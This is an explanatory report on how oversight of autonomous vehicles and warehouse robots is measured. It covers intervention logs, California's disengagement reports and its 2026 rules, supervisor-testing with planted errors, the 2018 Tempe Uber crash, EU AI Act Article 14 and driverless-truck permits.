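Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out a log of this kind for a software monitor in a driverless car. The monitor checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. A human supervisor does a similar job less regularly, so the scheme carries over to people only by analogy. These are the invented entries they use as an example:

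| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Monitor's decision | Correct decision | How reviewers know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | Intervene | Intervene | Replay | Correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | Intervene | Intervene | Replay | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | Intervene | Allow | Replay | False alarm |
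| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | Allow | Intervene | Observed | Missed danger |

Every judgment about an intervention depends on a replay, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Entry 418 also belongs in a different record from the rest, because the car was going slightly faster than the 10 to 15 metres a second that the assessment covers. The assessment is also limited to one software version, in dry daylight at city junctions.

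In the complete example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in those conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds, even though they can be evidence of very different things.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a forklift's person detector is sound. A sound detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 decisions and misses a person once in a million. A faulty one raises just as many false alarms but misses a person once in 1,000. The detector then fails on its next decision:

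| What the log shows | Confidence that the detector is sound |
|---|---|
| A false alarm | 90% |
| A failure of unknown type | 82% |
| A missed person | under 1% |

If the forklift had failed to detect a person, engineers with only the coarse log would still be fairly confident in a detector that was almost certainly faulty.

Salako and Muhammad found that even under conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way of reasoning, the level of detail in a log can affect how much evidence is needed to restore confidence after a failure. It makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. Restoring 95% confidence takes about ten billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't give the type of failure, but about ten trillion if it does.

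Even the larger number holds only if the engineers have grounds to say that any such monitor will occasionally make both kinds of error. If they can say only that its total failure rate is above zero, a good monitor might never make the kind of error they have just seen. In the worst case, that single failure then rules out that the monitor is good, and no amount of further operation restores confidence. The coarse log hides this possibility. The method calculates the worst case using only the facts it is given, so leaving out the type of failure can make its answer too optimistic.

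Engineers who no longer know which failures were false alarms and which were missed dangers can repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result. With two failures, they would try two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each. This doesn't correct wrong verdicts from a replay, and Salako and Muhammad leave those errors out of their model.

### California's disengagement reports

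The best-known public attempt to count interventions began in 2014, when California started requiring companies that tested driverless cars to report every "disengagement" once a year. *Developing IncidentUI* quotes the definition of a disengagement as the car leaving autonomous mode because its technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports, and people soon used them to rank companies. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* put Google's project, now Waymo, far ahead of its competitors. Waymo (2019) publicised that its rate had halved in 2018, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles.

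The figures were a poor basis for ranking companies. City streets full of pedestrians are much harder than motorways, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data did not include the type of road. It adds that a company's technology could change within a year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) notes that the data also excluded testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, and all operation under a commercial permit.

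Companies also differed in when they told drivers to take over. Apple explained its high disengagement count in a letter to the DMV, quoted in The Loop's *Apple’s self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019). Its system could not yet handle all conditions, so it told drivers to take over proactively.

The definition of a takeover alone could greatly change the reported rate. Schwall and colleagues count every time the car left autonomous mode for any reason. If the 27 takeovers that prevented a contact were less than 0.1% of the total, Waymo's drivers must have taken over more than 27,000 times in 6.1 million miles, or at least once every 226 miles on average. That is about 49 times the rate Waymo reported in California for the year before. The places and years differ, but most of the gap probably comes from California's narrower definition.

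Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a general problem with data that regulators collect for monitoring. A count can be accurate and still be useless for comparing two systems. They argue that anyone making a comparison should first state what ability the events are meant to measure, how many opportunities each system had to produce an event, what conditions it operated in, and who decided what to record. The same objection applies to the national reports of driverless-car crashes, which give the number of crashes but not the miles driven.

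### A count that penalised caution

A safety driver in an experimental car is usually right to take over early, but under California's system each early takeover could make the company look worse. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the driverless-car company Cruise, said its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users or to be careful. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports his view that counting takeovers was also leading companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places.

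Vogt criticised the measure even though Cruise's result had improved. According to Claims Journal (2020), the distance Cruise drove per disengagement rose by 134% in 2019. Waymo, which had publicised its own result a year earlier, was also criticising the measure by then. A DMV spokesman said that the reports were never meant for comparing companies, but investors and journalists had little else to compare them by.

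This incentive works even if no manager tells drivers to hold back, as long as they know the number of interventions matters and have to fill in a form for each one. A factory that pays a bonus for fewer interventions creates the same problem, at a stage when the supervisor is the main protection against the machine's mistakes.

### What the 2026 rules require instead

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace the yearly disengagement report with several separate measures, most of them monthly. The details are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

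| Measure | What the company reports during testing |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck, for how long, what people tried and how they moved it |
| Hard braking | Each time the system slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
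| Distance | Autonomous miles for each vehicle, with and without a test driver |
| Crashes | The full report that the company sends to the national regulator |
| Traffic violations | Each notice that a police officer issues to the company |

Hard braking is a useful addition because the car's instruments measure it, so the number doesn't depend on how cautious the driver is. The company must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". Companies must report every system failure, so they can't leave one out of the public record because a simulation predicts it would have ended harmlessly.

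The main loss is data on cautious takeovers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and that companies and others had asked for the change. It describes the old reports as covering even routine interventions, which is broader than the old definition, so people evidently disagreed about what the count should include.

Companies now have to decide whether a driver took over because of a system failure or out of caution. If a driver brakes for a cyclist before the car does, the system probably failed, unless it had detected the cyclist and was about to brake. Only the company has the data to find out. The hard-braking report doesn't help, because it covers braking by the system, not by the driver. A site considering a promotion should therefore keep cautious takeovers in its own log and replay them, even where no regulator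 asks for them.

### Help from a distance

A vehicle with nobody at the wheel may still depend on people in a control room. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal when it can't handle a situation. If an assistant tells the vehicle that it may pass a parked lorry, for example, the vehicle still does the driving itself.

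An intervention count can miss this help. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* discusses 6,400 miles that Cruise drove with no safety driver and no disengagements. With nobody in the car, only a stop order from the control room or a software failure would have counted as a disengagement, so a car could have requested advice frequently without adding to the count.

The new rules close part of this gap. A company must report whether it tried remote assistance before someone moved a stuck vehicle, and its safety case must describe what triggers a request and how quickly people respond. But none of the monthly testing reports includes the number of requests that a remote assistant resolves before the vehicle gets stuck.

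In a warehouse, the number of forklifts one person can look after can decide whether promoting them to more autonomy makes sense. Suppose a forklift has no takeovers in a month but sends three help requests an hour, each taking two minutes to answer. That uses six minutes of staff time every hour, so one person could look after at most ten such forklifts, and fewer in practice because requests will overlap. The site should log how often the forklift requests help, how long it waits, how much attention it takes and what it does if nobody answers.

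Requests for help belong in a separate column from takeovers, because a forklift that stops to request help has detected its own limit. Reviewers can still judge requests the same way they judge takeovers, and can also count how many of the answers were wrong.

### Learning from corrections

Interventions can also improve the machine. In human-gated imitation learning, a person watches the machine work, takes over when it is likely to fail, demonstrates what to do and hands control back. Engineers then retrain the machine on these corrections. Like DAgger, the method provides examples from situations the machine's own mistakes create, but the person decides when to take control instead of labelling every situation afterwards.

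HIL-SERL, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, combines human corrections with trial and error. A robot arm practises a task, such as pushing a memory module into a circuit board, and gets a reward when it succeeds. A person steps in when the arm gets stuck, often at first and less as it improves. The robots reached nearly perfect success rates after one to two and a half hours of practice, and succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only by imitation.

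The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced a related method, Recap, in November 2025. Recap trains a second model to estimate how well a task is going at each moment. The robot then learns to prefer actions that raised this estimate, and treats human corrections as good actions. The company reports that Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry.

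The quality of the log also affects this training. If engineers train the forklift on all 80 interventions from the earlier example, 30 will teach it to stop unnecessarily. The 20 missed cases contain no correction, so the forklift can learn from them only if reviewers find them and work out what it should have done.

Once engineers have trained a system on an intervention, they can't use that intervention as an independent test of the system. The forklift may have learned to handle that one crossing without getting better at crossings in general. Schwall and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the 2019 takeovers with the software the cars had used at the time. A newer version had benefited from lessons learned from those takeovers, so its score could have been misleading.

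Old interventions are useful for checking that a fault hasn't come back, and Waymo adds its takeovers to a library of test scenarios for this purpose. To estimate how often the new version will fail, engineers need events that weren't used to build it. They can set some aside before training, but they should split the log by incident or by day rather than by individual reading. If one dirty lens caused four stops in an hour, and three go into the training data and one into the test, the system is tested on a fault it has already trained on. The reserved events also stop giving a fair estimate if engineers keep using them to choose between versions.

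The safest test is to freeze the software and run it on new work. Suppose the retrained forklift, in replay, correctly handles 45 of the 50 situations that had needed intervention. This suggests that its rate of needing help has fallen by 90%, from 0.7% to 0.07% of moves. If reviewers then find that it needed help 30 times in the next 10,000 supervised moves, the true improvement is probably closer to 57%, and the site should use the new rate of 0.3% to decide whether to promote it.

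## Testing whether supervisors catch errors

If a forklift needs help in 0.7% of its moves, its supervisor has 70 chances to catch an error in 10,000 moves. If engineers improve it until it needs help only once in 10,000 moves, a supervisor who watches 500 moves a day gets one such chance in 20 working days. The log will then show no interventions for weeks, whether or not the supervisor is paying attention. Reviewing the log doesn't help much, because it contains almost no errors that the supervisor could have missed. The site therefore has to test the supervisor to find out whether they would catch the next error.

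### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants. Automation leaves operators mainly to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice may make it swing above and below the target. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

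Supervisors also need to know what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

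Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect rare faults, which leaves the question of who will notice if an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

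In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey describe how automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or miss a problem it didn't report. They also describe complacency, which means checking an automated process too little. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. A warehouse therefore can't assume its most experienced drivers will be attentive supervisors.

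### When the machine starts to choose

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find out how people's performance changes as machines take over more of a job. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these degrees and correlated the ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

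| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations measure how consistent an effect was, not how large.

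This boundary comes earlier than the step from advising to acting. A screen in the forklift's cab that shows the distance to each rack only analyses information, but one that recommends aisle 3 has already selected an action. The driver may therefore start to lose awareness while the machine is still only recommending. Promoting the machine to acting then also takes away the driver's practice at steering and braking. A site should test its drivers while the machine is advising and again after the promotion, because the first result may no longer hold.

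Keeping the last decision with a person may help with monitoring. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot still controlled the weapon's release than when the computer controlled that too.

Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people controlling a simulated robotic arm, a task closer to factory work. In the meta-analysis, their experiment had the strongest possible correlations in both directions. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of what was happening.

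Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work, where the parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways. Their doubt is reasonable, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving. A site can use this research to decide what to test, but not to estimate how many errors its own supervisors will miss.

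### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how much the car depended on the person in the driver's seat.

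The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software was allowed to use. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such situations, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

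The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. A full stop took 2.1 seconds, so the operator had to notice the danger before the software detected the emergency, because waiting until then would have left too little time.

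Nothing in her record pointed to a problem. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never been reprimanded. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of this measures whether someone notices a hazard.

A camera in the car recorded the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched the operator's videos before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, mostly by checking videos after someone had reported a possible violation. It kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was.

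About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second person in each car. That person had labelled unusual events on a laptop, until a tablet made the task simple enough for the driver. The change let Uber run more test cars, but it removed someone who might have seen the woman or told the driver to put the phone away.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept the emergency braking on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A camera like this can detect a driver looking at a phone, but a driver can face the road and still not notice that the car has failed to slow down.

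### Planting errors

Airport security services test attention more directly. Their software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then reveals that it was a test. Weber and Taneja recommend similar planted checks for people who review the work of software agents.

Planting errors is easy when a machine acts on approval. The site can put a bad plan on the operator's tablet, such as a lift to the top shelf while someone stands below, and have separate software block the plan if the operator approves it. When a forklift works under supervision, it has to move for the test to be realistic. It might fetch the wrong pallet, or drive slowly towards a foam dummy in a closed aisle with its safety scanner still on. In a control room, the site can replace a live picture with a recorded near miss, as long as someone else watches the live picture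 in the meantime.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting the computer. A site can reduce this risk by telling supervisors that it runs tests, revealing each test right afterwards, and leaving planted errors out of the machine's track record.

Frequent tests can also raise a supervisor's catch rate. Someone who expects a planted error every ten minutes will probably watch more closely than someone who sees a real error once a month. If so, the tests are themselves a safeguard, and the site can't rely on the measured catch rate after it stops them. The tests should also cover the whole shift, since a supervisor who does well in the morning may do worse by late afternoon.

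### Correcting the machine's error rate

Suppose a site plants 20 errors over a month and the supervisor catches 14, or 70%. In the same month, the forklift makes 10,000 moves and the supervisor catches 28 real errors. If the supervisor catches real errors at the same rate, the forklift made about

28 / 0.70 = 40

errors, of which 12 went unnoticed. Its error rate is then 0.40%, not the 0.28% in the log. If the site's limit for promotion is 0.3%, the forklift passes on the raw figure but fails on the corrected one.

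Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which puts the number of real errors between 32 and 61. The count of 28 caught errors is also subject to chance, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 25 to 65. The site therefore can't say with confidence whether the forklift meets the limit. If the supervisor had caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to 60% to 79%.

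The correction also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Separating them by type can change the answer considerably:

| Type of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pallet | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Leaning load | 10 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 28 | 49 |

The estimate rises from 40 to 49 because most of the forklift's real errors were of the type the supervisor often missed. Ten tests of each type are too few for a precise figure, but they show that the site should start by making leaning loads easier to see.

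A record without interventions needs the same correction. If the supervisor catches a share c of errors, the 95% upper limit on the machine's error rate after T hours without an intervention is 3/(cT) instead of 3/T. A robot that would need 1,200 such hours under a supervisor who catches every error needs about 1,700 under one who catches 70%, and about 2,600 if the true catch rate is 46%.

### Reaction times and second reviewers

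Catching an error too late may be no better than missing it. For each planted error, the site can work out the last moment when a stop would have prevented harm and count only the catches made before then. If the supervisor caught 14 of 20 planted errors but stopped the forklift in time in only 11 of those cases, the useful catch rate is 55%. Average reaction time is a poor substitute for this rate, because a supervisor who usually reacts in one second but sometimes takes six can still have a good average.

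Double review tests people on real errors instead of planted ones. For example, two reviewers independently check the same 1,000 recorded moves. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 12 errors found by both. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 15 errors, or 80%, which suggests a total of about 20 / 0.80 = 25 errors. Together the reviewers found 23, so they probably both missed about two. The true number may be higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to see on a recording. Double review also measures how well people check recordings without time pressure, so it can't replace a test of the person who has to press stop.

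### How many machines one person can watch

A supervisor with several screens will miss some dangers just by looking at the wrong one. Suppose the supervisor looks at each of n screens in turn for s seconds, and a danger is visible for w seconds before it is too late to act. The chance of looking at the right screen in time is at most

(w + s) / (ns),

or 100% if the result is greater than 1. With three seconds per screen, the formula gives these chances:

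| Forklifts per supervisor | Danger visible for 3 seconds | Danger visible for 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 50% |

These are best cases, since they assume that the supervisor never pauses and recognises every danger instantly. Even so, one person supervising ten forklifts might reliably notice a load that is slowly slipping. The forklift's own scanner has to handle fast dangers, and the site should not count the supervisor as a second safeguard against them.

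A catch rate also applies only to the number of machines supervised in the test. If a supervisor caught 70% of planted errors while watching two forklifts, the site has to test again before it adds a third.

Supervisors may also stay more alert if they sometimes do the work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice in a simulator where that is impractical. A warehouse could have each supervisor drive a forklift for 20 minutes a day, which would also maintain the skills they need to take over.

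### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

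Article 14 also names automation bias, but requires only that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of it. It sets no minimum catch rate or reaction time. Awareness is weak protection if complacency affects experts as well as beginners, because a supervisor can know about automation bias and still miss the leaning load.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, the National Law Review reports. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under certain EU safety laws.

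Neither date brings most factory robots or forklifts directly under Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the Act's annex that leaves regulation mainly to each sector's own law. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that the Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A robot maker therefore has to watch for those requirements, while a company whose AI controls a safety function in a water supply should prepare for December 2027.

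### Safety or blame

Human supervision can prevent serious harm. Waymo's replays suggest that its test drivers prevented several serious collisions. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Legal rules can also protect supervisors from their own employers. A worker with a working stop button and clear authority to use it can more easily halt a machine when a manager wants to keep the line running.

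The opposing argument is that a company can meet such rules by appointing a supervisor to do a job that nobody can do well. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, because the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. If an accident follows, the company can still blame the supervisor for failing to stop it.

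The aftermath of the Tempe crash gives this argument some support. NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, but did not charge Uber. She had broken a clear rule by watching her phone, so the outcome was not simply scapegoating. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to remove the second operator, switch off the emergency braking and check the videos only rarely.

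Whether an oversight rule adds safety depends largely on whether anyone has to show that the oversight works. A rule could require companies to plant errors and report how many their supervisors catch while overseeing the actual number of machines assigned to them. That would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a duty to keep people aware of automation bias. It would also make it harder to shift blame, because a company that has measured a 70% catch rate knows that about three in ten errors will get past its supervisor and has to decide before an accident what else will stop them.

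## Driverless freight trucks

Freight trucks are the most complete public example of staged autonomy in logistics. California's regulations set out stages for driverless trucks, and the American company Aurora has taken its trucks through most of them on public roads in Texas. Companies rarely publish how they decide to give a warehouse robot more autonomy. Long-haul freight suits the staged method because a truck can drive the same motorway between the same two depots hundreds of times before anyone decides whether it still needs a driver.

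### California's three permits

California used to be the only state that banned large self-driving vehicles, according to E&E News' *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The state's DMV lifted the ban, which covered vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), in the rules of 28 April 2026 that also ended disengagement reports. A company now has to get three permits in order. It starts by testing with a safety driver at the wheel, then tests with nobody in the driver's seat, and can finally apply for deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. Each step has a minimum distance:

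| What the company wants to do | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deploy without a driver | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver |
| Make a major change to driverless testing | 25,000 miles with a safety driver | 250,000 miles with a safety driver |

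Ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day would cover 500,000 miles in 100 days. That is enough to reveal frequent faults but, as calculated earlier, provides little evidence about the death rate. California DMV also requires the supervised miles to cover all the conditions in which the truck will later drive without a driver, so a company that tests only on sunny afternoons can't qualify to run driverless trucks on rainy nights. But the rules don't set a minimum number of miles in rain or darkness.

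Up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles can come from other states, if the operating conditions there are the same or "comparable". The company must report system failures, crashes and hard braking from that driving, as it would for tests in California. The California DMV says comparable conditions share features such as road type, speed, climate, signs and lane markings. Miles driven on a flat desert motorway in Texas might therefore count towards a similar motorway in south-eastern California, but are unlikely to count towards a snowy mountain pass.

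Before deployment, the California DMV's adopted rules require 100,000 miles of driving in California with a driver and another 100,000 without one. The law firm Covington's summary gives the same total of 200,000 miles, but *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000.

A company that already tests without drivers needs new approval for any of seven changes, including a new area, a new type of road, different hours or days, a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, and a different make or model of truck. Before applying, it must test with a safety driver for the distance in the last row of the table. The rule sensibly requires supervision in the new conditions while driverless testing continues in the old ones. But the distance is the same for every change, so adding Sundays takes as many miles as adding another city.

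A new version of the driving software isn't on the list unless it also changes one of the seven things. The California DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten working days of any material change, but dropped this after companies said that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. A company could therefore replace the software that plans a truck's movements without driving any extra supervised miles. New software can invalidate much of a truck's record, so this gap is more serious than the excessive requirement for Sundays.

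### The safety case and its reader

The company must also provide a safety case describing its evidence on five subjects: equipment failures, the limits of the system when nothing has failed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. Covington counts 14 topics that the safety case must cover. For example, in the last draft before adoption, California DMV (2026) asks for the average and longest connection delays between a vehicle and its remote assistant, and for evidence that the operation can cope with them.

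The department can bring in outside experts to review the safety case, but it asks only for a description of how the evidence supports the company's argument, because the evidence may be too technical and bulky. This is a weakness, since the safety case has to provide most of the assurance about fatal crashes. An expert who sees only a description may not notice that a braking test used an empty trailer.

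Before it grants a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. The 500,000 miles are therefore a minimum for applying, and approval depends on the department's judgement.

Even a deployed truck has fixed operating limits. It can't use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. According to Cannon, the rules also exclude hazardous goods that require a warning placard, bulk liquids, oversize loads and household removals. A good driving record with ordinary freight doesn't lift these exclusions.

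### How a company can lose its permit

California DMV can demote a fleet without stopping it entirely. It can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a test driver to return to the cab. It can also suspend or revoke a permit, among other reasons, if:

- the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk;
- driverless vehicles operate outside their approved limits;
- the company fails to answer a request for information;
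- federal regulators order the operator off the road;
- the company no longer has the required insurance.

The department normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension, but it must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A company that loses its permit for supervised testing also loses its permit for driverless testing.

None of this happens automatically, because the rules don't set a number of crashes or system failures at which a truck loses authority. The department has to notice a problem in the reports and decide to act. A company can also get authority back fairly easily. It has to describe how it has dealt with the problem, and the department lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, without requiring a minimum distance under supervision first. It would be safer to require some supervised miles on the kind of road where the failure occurred, because a repair can sound convincing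 in the company's description and still not work.

### The first truck permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's first two permits for such trucks went to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak in August. Both permits require a safety driver, so Aurora had to start with supervised driving in California even though it had for more than a year been running trucks in Texas that it described as driverless. Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office.

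On 5 August, days before the department issued the permits, the Teamsters union asked a court in Alameda County to throw out the rules. Its main argument is that the department avoided a compulsory study of the economic effects by using a shortcut meant for minor changes, with costs or benefits of less than $50 million in the first year (Teamsters California, 2026). According to Missoula Current, the union wants the judge to stop the department from enforcing the rules and to declare them "major", which would make an impact assessment compulsory.

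The union says the department claimed that no jobs would disappear. The lawsuit suggests that the rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed truck drivers and affect a similar number of self-employed ones, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. These claims cover different periods. Few drivers are likely to lose their jobs while every test truck still needs one, but the later permits are meant to let trucks run without drivers. Counting only the first year of a staged programme leaves out most of its economic effect, so the union's argument for a longer-term study is reasonable whether or not the law required one.

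The lawsuit also says that the department failed to consider the danger to other people on the road. Peter Finn, a co-chair of Teamsters California, argues that the risks of Waymo's driverless taxis "scale up exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times as heavy. The increase is large, though not exponential. A truck 16 times as heavy as a car has about 75 times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as the car has at 30, so a mistake that would cause minor damage in a city could kill several people on a motorway.

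Supporters mostly argue that the rules will help business and improve oversight. The California DMV quotes its director, Steve Gordon, as saying the rules support the industry's growth while making companies more accountable. William Hall, who owns a container business at the Port of Oakland, says in ABC7 News' *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that trucking companies struggle to find and retain drivers and to keep them safe. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new approach obstructionist, in contrast to its history of adapting to new technology. These may be good reasons to want driverless trucks, but they don't show whether the department skipped a study the law required.

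If the union wins on procedure, the court won't have found that the trucks are unsafe, and the department could adopt similar rules after doing the study. Politics could have a more lasting effect. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the roads (Mishra, 2026), but Xavier Becerra promised while running for governor to reverse the new rules. Teamsters California also cites a poll in which four in five voters supported a law requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Such a law would keep trucks at the supervised stage permanently, however good their record.

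### Texas leaves the stages to the company

Texas has never required a minimum test distance. Under a 2017 law, a company could run a vehicle without a driver if the vehicle was insured, carried a recording device, met federal standards and could obey traffic laws. The company didn't have to apply for a permit, so it could decide for itself when to remove the driver.

Since May 2026, a newer law, Senate Bill 2807, has required companies to get authorisation from the state's own Department of Motor Vehicles before operating driverless vehicles commercially. A company has to certify, among other things, that its vehicles can come to a safe stop if the driving system fails, and it has to give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public. But the law still doesn't require a period with a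 safety driver or a safety case like California's.

A company in Texas can therefore skip the supervised stage if it accepts the risk. Aurora didn't skip it, probably because it also has to convince customers, insurers and truck makers. In California a public body checks the argument for promotion to the next stage, whereas a company in Texas largely judges its own evidence, even though it profits from the promotion.

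### Aurora's path to an empty seat

Aurora began hauling freight for customers between Dallas and Houston in 2021 with safety drivers on board. By the spring of 2025, its supervised trucks had driven about three million miles and delivered more than 10,000 loads. These trips exposed the system to ordinary traffic and delivery schedules on the route it would later drive without a safety driver.

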